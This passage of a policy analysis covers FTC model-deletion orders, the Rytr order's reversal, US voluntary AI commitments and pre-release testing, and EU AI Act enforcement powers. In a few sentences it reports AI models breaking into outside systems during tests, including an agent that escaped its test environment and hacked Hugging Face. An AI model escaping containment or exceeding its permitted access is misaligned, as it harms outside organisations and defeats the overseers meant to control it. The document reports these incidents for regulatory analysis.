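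A developer can also prepare for deletion by splitting the training data into portions, training a small model on each, and combining the models' answers. If one portion turns out to be unlawful, the developer drops or retrains only the model trained on it. In one experiment with image classifiers that Achille and colleagues reproduce, removing data this way took as little as 0.3% of the computation needed for full retraining, but the classifiers made more mistakes. The method also fails if the unlawful data is spread across every portion, and it cannot help a developer who has already trained a single large model.

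Some legal scholars and engineers argue that a developer who copied data unlawfully is still liable even if unlearning works perfectly, so that the altered model gives exactly the same range of answers as one that never saw the data (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). They reason that the copying was complete when it happened, much as a thief who returns stolen goods has still committed theft.

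This is a good argument for liability but a poor one for destroying the model. The thief who returns the goods may still deserve punishment, but there is nothing left to take back. Likewise, if the altered model really is equivalent to a lawful one, the developer has kept only the time and money it saved by not retraining from scratch, and a court could award damages for that. The practical objection to unlearning is more persuasive, because unlearning does not yet work that well and a regulator would struggle to check whether it had worked.

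### No company has contested deletion at a hearing

None of the four orders followed a hearing in which the company defended its model. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it gave up its rights to written findings of fact and court review. The public had 30 days to comment on the proposed Everalbum order. Federal judges approved the WW and Rite Aid settlements but did not have to decide disputed facts or whether deletion went too far.

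Cambridge Analytica neither settled nor answered the FTC's complaint, so the agency's rules allowed the commissioners to treat the allegations as true. The company had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, more than a year before the complaint. The FTC served the papers on the company and its bankruptcy trustee, and the commissioners accepted small changes to the order that the trustee suggested. The company therefore had notice and a chance to answer, but nobody argued against deletion.

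Due process allows this, since a company may give up its right to a hearing. But as a result, the FTC's practice has produced very little law. Wilf-Townsend thinks the *AMG* ruling leaves room for deletion, because deletion restricts a company's future conduct rather than taking its past profits. No court in these four cases tested that view, or had to decide how much unlawful data justifies destroying a model or what evidence the FTC needs.

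The companies probably had little reason to contest the orders. Cambridge Analytica was defunct, Everalbum paid no fine and had already closed its app, and WW may have had no model to delete. A developer whose main product was at stake would have far more to lose. It could demand a full hearing before the FTC and then appeal to a federal court, and the settlements are a poor guide to how such a case would end.

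The third parties in the Rite Aid case had neither agreed to a settlement nor had a hearing, but the order required Rite Aid to tell them to delete their models. Lee notes that it is unclear what happens if they refuse. The FTC might have to bring a separate case against each of them, in which they could defend themselves.

### Checking that a model is gone

The FTC depends heavily on companies to report their own compliance. Everalbum had to state under penalty of perjury that it had destroyed the models, and in January 2022, by then called Paravision, it reported that it had. The law firm Mintz (2024) takes this report as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The report is only the company's own claim, though lying would have been a serious risk for a business that was still operating.

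The Cambridge Analytica case shows why a company's word that it has deleted something may not be enough. After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that Kogan and the consultancy's affiliates delete the data. Kogan and one of the affiliates certified that they had. Almost four years later, Phillips recorded that people or companies still held the data, models based on it, or both. Lying in those certifications carried less risk than lying to the FTC under oath, because they went to Facebook rather than the government. But both kinds of certification are hard to verify, because an inspector who finds no copy of a model on a company's servers cannot rule out one on an employee's laptop or in a customer's cloud account.

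Deletion orders are also hard to enforce when a company uses an old model to help train a new one and then deletes the old one. The new model may count as one developed "in part" from the tainted data, but an inspector cannot easily tell by testing it. Achille and colleagues explain that a large model contains so many overlapping statistical patterns that it is very hard to work out what any particular piece of training data contributed. The inspector would need the company's own records of which data and earlier models went into each version.

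The Everalbum order gave the FTC some ways to check compliance. For 20 years the agency can demand further sworn reports, inspect records at ten days' notice and pose as a customer. It can also interview employees who agree to talk. These powers make it more likely that a whistleblower or a careless email will expose a lie, and each violation can lead to civil penalties. The order does not give the FTC a standing right to search the company's computers, although the agency keeps its general power to compel evidence.

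The orders also let a company delay deleting a model if another law, a court order or a government agency requires the company to keep it, for example as evidence in a lawsuit. Everalbum had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, and to confirm under oath that it had deleted it once that reason no longer applied. The exception is sensible because destroying a model also destroys the best evidence of what went into it, but it means that a company can lawfully keep a model for years after being ordered to delete it.

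### The Rytr reversal

The FTC can also set aside its own orders, as it did on 22 December 2025 with an order against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant. The order had banned Rytr from offering any service for generating customer reviews or testimonials, but had not required it to delete a model.

The FTC brought the original case in 2024, when it had a Democratic majority. It alleged that Rytr's review tool produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little input, and that some subscribers had generated them in huge numbers. It concluded that the tool had almost no legitimate use. Rytr accepted the ban in a consent order of 16 December 2024, from which two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. The following month President Trump took office and made Ferguson chairman. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan,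 told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the new leadership concluded that the 2024 complaint had not described a violation. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive, but only in certain situations, such as when its product is inherently deceptive or it has reason to know that customers will use it to deceive. The complaint did not allege that Rytr had such knowledge, or even that anyone had published the reviews. It also did not give enough facts to show that consumers had suffered, or were likely to suffer, substantial injury. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the original theory would also make a maker of pencils or word processors liable. The commissioners reasoned that because the original order corrected no violation, it burdened innovation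 without protecting anyone.

The comparison with pencils is open to criticism, because a pencil does not make up details about a product its user has never tried. According to the 2024 complaint, Rytr's tool could generate reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr also arguably had reason to suspect misuse, since a subscriber who generates thousands of reviews is unlikely to have bought thousands of products. The new leadership has a stronger argument about injury, because a fake review that nobody publishes deceives no one. But the commissioners cancelled the whole order, when a weak complaint might have justified a narrower one, such as a limit on the number of reviews per subscriber.

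The procedure was also one-sided, because nobody in it had a reason to defend the ban. Rytr consented to the cancellation and waived the usual step in which the FTC explains its proposal and gives the company 30 days to answer. The vote was two to zero. Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were the only members of a commission that normally has five. According to *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency had reopened orders on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, and nearly always to modify them. The firm, which had represented Everalbum, expected state regulators to bring more of these cases if federal priorities changed.

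Rytr could start selling its review tool again as soon as the FTC lifted the ban. If the FTC had instead made Rytr destroy a model, cancelling the order a year later would not have restored it. An agency whose view of the law can change with an election therefore has good reason to hold a full hearing before ordering deletion, or to order a company to stop using a model while the dispute continues.

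### Destruction under copyright law

Copyright owners can go to court themselves rather than rely on the FTC. Under Section 503 of the Copyright Act, a federal court can impound allegedly infringing copies during a lawsuit and order their destruction in its final judgment. The court can do the same with "articles by means of which" someone could reproduce unlawful copies, such as printing plates, and this might include an AI model.

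A copyright owner could also argue that the model is itself an infringing copy. US law defines a copy as something stable enough to last, from which a person can perceive the work directly or with a machine. Utsunomiya and colleagues contend that model weights qualify, because they are permanent files and researchers have extracted training material from them. The argument is strongest for material that a model has memorised. An author whose book only slightly influenced the weights would find it much harder to show that they contain a copy of it.

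Under Section 503, a court "may" order destruction, so a copyright owner who wins has no automatic right to it. *The New York Times* asked for the destruction of models trained on its articles when it sued OpenAI in 2023. Wilf-Townsend (2024) argued in *Ordering Model Deletion* that this remedy would probably be disproportionate and contrary to law in such a case. The suit was still pending in November 2026, and no American court appears to have ordered an AI model destroyed under Section 503 by then.

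Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books settled for $1.5 billion. The company agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. The judge had already ruled that the training itself was fair use, which left the authors little basis for demanding that the models be destroyed too.

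## Voluntary commitments and pre-release testing in the United States

The FTC's deletion orders came years after the companies had trained their models. Other federal officials have tried to act earlier by asking companies for safety commitments and for access to new models before release. Companies are formally free to refuse these requests, but whether they can do so in practice became a pressing question in June 2026, when OpenAI held back a model at the White House's request.

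| Date | Agreement | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| September 2023 | White House commitments | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| July 2024 | White House commitments | Apple |
| August 2024 | Testing agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 5 May 2026 | Testing agreements | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
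| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |

### The 2023 commitments and what became of them

The Biden White House obtained eight commitments from the companies. They promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect the weights of unreleased models, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments, which concerned public trust, were to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as detecting cancer. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The White House set no penalties for breaking them and assigned nobody to check compliance.

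Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

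Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% fits their other figures, because none of the other five companies scored above 66.7%, so the average cannot exceed 21%. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, but their 92% average is inflated because those that make no audio or images passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

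The scores measure what companies published, and only one of the eight commitments was about publishing, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. A company may also have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. High scores are also hard to interpret. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September 2023 group averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments.

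To find out whether a voluntary programme changes behaviour, researchers need to compare companies that joined with companies that did not. Andrew King and Michael Lenox made that comparison in their 2000 study of Responsible Care, an environmental and safety programme run by the American chemical industry's trade association. They found from chemical plants' reported toxic emissions that members were improving no faster than non-members, and if anything more slowly. The programme had no explicit sanctions at the time, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult without them.

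Chemical plants differ from AI models in many ways, so the result is only suggestive. King and Lenox could do the study only because a federal law required plants to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined the programme. AI companies publish no comparable record of how well they guard their weights or how dangerous their unreleased models are.

### The testing agreements with CAISI

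The testing agreements are more concrete than the 2023 commitments because they let government staff use the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the center later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. When Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

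Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a tester asks a finished product to help with a cyberattack and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not what the model could have done without it. Testing a version with weaker safeguards can show how much damage someone might do by stealing the model or getting around its safeguards. Outsiders cannot easily get such a version unless the developer provides it, which is probably the best argument for the agreements.

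Testing at this level takes skilled people and a lot of computing power. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, points out in Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026) that CAISI has far less of both than the big technology companies. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Microsoft, which regularly tests its own models, nevertheless told Gold that CAISI adds scientific and national security expertise. That seems plausible, since government specialists may know about threats that company staff are not cleared to hear about.

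CAISI has since lost much of its independence. In April 2026 the White House asked the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher who had started only days earlier, to resign. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the center to stop publishing its assessments, and White House officials had it take down its announcement of the May agreements. These details come from anonymous sources in a Wall Street Journal report, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times). By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

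OpenAI has lobbied for a stronger, better-funded CAISI. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to do that, so OpenAI's support is some evidence that the testing is useful to developers. But OpenAI may also have preferred a small, friendly testing body to the security agencies that were taking over the work.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

On his first day back in office, President Trump had revoked a Biden-era requirement for AI companies to give the government their safety test results. Officials changed their approach after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so capable at cyberattacks that the company restricted it to selected organisations. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. It provides for review in four steps:

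1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will be covered.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
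4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. It sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model to themselves, so a developer that followed every step could wait much longer than 30 days before selling to the public. An earlier plan had set the review period at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

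Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note, points out that the government had previously relied on thresholds of computing power to identify advanced models. A capability test is a better guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. It makes planning harder, though, because a company can count the computing power it has used but cannot measure its model against a secret test unless the government shares the results. Secrecy is still useful, because a published benchmark would show adversaries which attacks the government can recognise.

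The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This stops officials from citing that section as their authority, but it does not ban licensing, because another clause preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws, including export controls. Under a further clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer cannot sue under it if the NSA's director wrongly decides that a model is covered.

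Lawyers who advised companies on the order were cautious about calling it voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but points to the mechanisms it creates, including a government-managed review window. Mondaq warns that participation may prove nearly mandatory, because companies that stay out risk damage to their reputations and national security scrutiny.

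### The framework that the White House kept secret

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework with developers, and they met the deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials briefed a wider group of companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that a company outside the group would therefore have to decide whether to opt in without reading the terms.

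Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records. It sued on 1 September, complaining of a "secret de facto regulatory regime", a phrase that Berg (2026), in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, quotes. Later that month the two sides agreed on a shorter list of documents. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index:

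- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Among other grounds, the government withheld it because disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".
- A draft executive order from May contains officials' discussion of legal authority. The government treats it as confidential legal advice and internal deliberation.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI developers, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that name the partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

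The national security argument is hard to reconcile with what the White House had said in August. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and the official who refused to release the framework told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" it just because it was unclassified. Officials could have classified it later, and some passages may well be sensitive. It is less clear why the government could not release at least the parts about confidentiality or how a company applies. No court appears to have ruled on the government's reasons.

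Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) also argues that the framework has no legal authority. The order cites only the president's general powers under the Constitution and federal law, not a particular statute. That is probably enough if companies can really decline to take part, since officials do not need a statute to make a request, but it is a serious problem if they cannot. The legal question therefore depends largely on how voluntary the scheme is, and the best evidence on that comes from a model that OpenAI released before the framework existed.

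### OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed officials its next model, GPT-5.6, before its launch. Two White House offices, Cairncross's and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked the company to limit the release to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model had abilities like those of Mythos.

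On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI reported that the strongest version, Sol, had found the beginnings of attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but had not produced a working one, and so stayed below the highest risk level in the company's own safety policy. According to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, ending the restriction after 13 days.

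OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and some evidence supports this. No agency issued an order. Axios's source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, earlier that month, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation. Anthropic had also restricted Mythos in April on its own initiative, so a cautious developer might have chosen a limited release anyway. OpenAI also felt free to criticise the arrangement. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

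But OpenAI also knew the risk of falling out with the government. Two days before the preview, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had just acted against Anthropic. According to Axios, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Such approval before release is hard to distinguish from the preclearance that the June order disclaims.

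The deterrence arithmetic for fines also applies to requests. Suppose agreeing to a request delays a model's release by two weeks, while refusing risks an order that would delay it by ten. Refusing then means a longer delay on average if the chance of an order exceeds 20%. OpenAI seems to have reasoned similarly. According to The Information, Altman told staff that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

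The request was therefore legally voluntary, but OpenAI had strong reasons to think that refusing would leave it worse off than agreeing. The request also went beyond testing, which places little burden on a developer, to vetting customers, which gives officials influence over who can buy the product. The index of withheld records suggests that the vetting continued after GPT-5.6, because the messages naming cleared partners went on for more than two months after the model's public release.

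Pressure of this kind can have a place in a cooperative scheme. Under the enforcement pyramid, a regulator that got a dangerous model delayed by two weeks without going to court would have succeeded. But OpenAI had neither capped sanctions nor appeals to a court, the two safeguards that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted alongside the pyramid. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, described the result to Fortune as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power.

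### Arguments for and against relying on cooperation

Cooperation is attractive partly because it is fast. Agencies designed the framework in 60 days, and OpenAI changed its launch plans within days of a request. Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, and a regulation can take years, by which time it might cover models that nobody uses any more. Companies also have less reason to hide bad results from a tester who cannot fine them. An inspector with legal powers could demand the model, but would still depend on the company's engineers to explain how it works and what they worry about.

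The US commitments share the weakness that Responsible Care exposed, since a company that leaves a voluntary scheme faces no formal penalty. After a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, six companies signed an accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, officials announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

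The auditors under the accord are an improvement on 2023, when nobody had to check whether companies kept their commitments. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies publish what they did to meet each commitment, for instance six months after making it, so that outsiders could verify their actions.

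Without a public record, it is also hard to tell whether officials treat companies equally. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to Congress's audit office. Smaller developers and researchers cannot find out where the threshold is or how consistently the NSA applies it. The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, but publishing the number of models tested, the length of each review, and the number of customers officials turned down would not help an attacker.

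A company that objects has nowhere to appeal. Courts review what agencies decide, and in the GPT-5.6 case the government could say that OpenAI had made the decision. OpenAI knew about the request and could argue with officials in private, but it had no published criteria to cite and no neutral party to decide the dispute. A business that officials kept off the list of partners was worse off, because it might never learn that OpenAI had proposed it. If the Commerce Department had issued a formal order instead, OpenAI would have been in a weaker commercial position but could have challenged the order in court.

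## The EU's code of practice and the AI Office's powers

No statute backed the White House's request that OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can rely on the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and manage the risks. If a developer fails to do so, the Commission can fine it or tell it to withdraw the model from the EU market. But the Act also provides for a voluntary code of practice that shows companies how to comply, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, prefers to talk with companies before using these powers.

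### Writing and signing the code

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every developer that places such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

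The code fills in details that the Act leaves open, such as how much testing is enough and how a developer should weigh one risk against another. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, taking comments on successive drafts from more than 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and campaigners. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. The experts decided on the wording, so the companies could not veto a clause. But the companies had some leverage, because a code that nobody signed would have been of little use to the Commission.

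A company that signs the code of practice gets an accepted way of showing that it complies with the Act. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust, while other companies will receive more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not give immunity, because the duties come from the Act and the code is only one way to meet them.

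*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected that the copyright rules went too far.

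Meta still has to obey the Act and must show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. A company that declined the White House commitments of 2023 had no such legal duty. If Kaplan is right that the code requires more than the law does, Meta's refusal may be rational, because it can do only what the law requires and put up with extra questions.

Leniency towards signatories makes sense only if signing is evidence of how a company behaves. King and Lenox found no such evidence among the chemical companies that joined Responsible Care, although that programme, unlike the AI Act, had no sanctions. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code before they disclosed, in July 2026, that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

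### From informal talks to withdrawal

The duties applied for a year before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. During that year, AI Office staff held what they call technical compliance dialogues with developers, discussing how each one assessed and reduced risks. The Commission said in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that these dialogues would remain its "first tool of choice", and that it might use its formal powers where they were not sufficient.

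The mildest formal power is the request for information. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can ask for the documentation a developer must keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also test one of the most advanced models to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Under the Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can require the model weights, access to the computers that run the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch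 off logging so that it cannot record what the testers do. These powers are much stronger than those of CAISI, the US testing centre, which tests what developers agree to hand over. They also make the Commission responsible for protecting any model weights it obtains, which are very valuable.

Article 93 covers the most intrusive steps. The Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall would come too late if people had already downloaded the model's published weights.

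Before requesting any of these measures, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue. If the developer of one of the most advanced models then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour. The procedure also resembles the FTC's consent orders and probably has the same drawback, because settling a case this way leaves the meaning of the law undecided. If the company breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

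Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, fails to answer a request for information, refuses access to a model or does not carry out a requested measure.

Christoph describes these powers as designed to escalate in sequence, much like the enforcement pyramid, but they differ from it in two important ways. In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, a fine comes well below a shutdown, whereas here the fine enforces the withdrawal. The maximum fine is also the same whether a developer ignores a letter or keeps selling a model after the Commission has told it to stop.

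The other difference is that the Commission can skip steps when it escalates enforcement. Structured dialogue is optional at every stage. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens any proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, based on a first look at the evidence, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Braithwaite's theory also allows regulators to skip steps but doesn't offer a test for when they should. The Commission now has such a test, although its officials would still have to forecast the damage.

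This emergency power may be open to challenge. The Commission wrote it into its own procedural regulation, citing two articles of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fining proceedings. A developer could argue that an arrangement for fining proceedings cannot include an order to stop selling a model before any proceedings have begun. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it ask for a model's withdrawal, and that the regulation only specifies how it should act when time is short.

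### What a 3% cap can deter

The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% figure applies when turnover exceeds €500 million. Article 101 sets the same cap for all four grounds for a fine, although Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% for developers that ignore information requests or deny access.

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €2 billion gains €50 million by skipping some of the testing that the Act requires. It faces a fine of at most €60 million, which deters it only if the chance of paying exceeds 50/60, or about 83%.

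| Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of the maximum fine needed to deter a €50 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| €300 million | €15 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| €2 billion | €60 million | More than 83% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | More than 8% |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | More than 0.6% |

For a company with a turnover below about €1.67 billion, the fine would be smaller than the gain even if it were certain to be imposed. The threat looks formidable for the largest companies. Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

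The table, however, makes the cap look like a stronger deterrent than it is, because a large company usually gains more from the same breach than a small one. If a company with a turnover above €500 million would gain 1% of turnover from a breach, the chance of a maximum fine has to exceed one in three to deter it. If it would gain more than 3%, no fine under the cap can deter it. The Commission must also keep each fine proportionate to the breach, so most fines would probably fall well short of the maximum.

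Young developers are the hardest to deter with fines, because the maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, and a start-up with a dangerous model may have billions from investors but very few customers. Losing access to the EU market could matter far more to it than a fine. A company with a turnover of €300 million that expected to earn €100 million a year in Europe would lose many times the €15 million cap if it had to withdraw for good. The Commission is also in a better position than the authorities pursuing Clearview, because the big AI developers have European customers and offices they would not want to lose.

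### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. The law-firm note on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A Commission spokesman had also confirmed the requests by that date, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

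The Commission sent one set of questions, on copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission sent the other set, on safety, to developers of some of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside testers, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

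Virkkunen explained that some developers had received no formal request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Companies that had ignored informal questions did receive one. This escalation from dialogue to formal requests is roughly how responsive regulation is meant to work.

The letters were mild. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, companies may decline to answer a simple request, and the Commission has to issue a formal decision to compel them. Article 91 makes no such distinction and requires the developer to answer. But according to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not responding.

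The Commission did not name the recipients, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not tell reporters whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. He said dialogue with all the companies was continuing, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. In October it emerged that both had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

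Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that its rules for models apply to developers that have placed a model on the EU market, whereas these incidents happened during tests. Virkkunen thinks the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If she is wrong, the Commission could not act until a model was released, even if the model had already shown it could break into other people's computers.

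By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It was also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission appears to have announced no fine or withdrawal by early December.

### Acting early or talking first

Shortly before the powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups wrote to Virkkunen and to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident, since some of the worst risks, such as help with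 biological weapons, might give no visible warning.

Christoph uses the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to make a similar case. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. It fined none of them in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms began to take the law more seriously once the Commission started asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. This is plausible, though Christoph offers no measure of how much the platforms changed.

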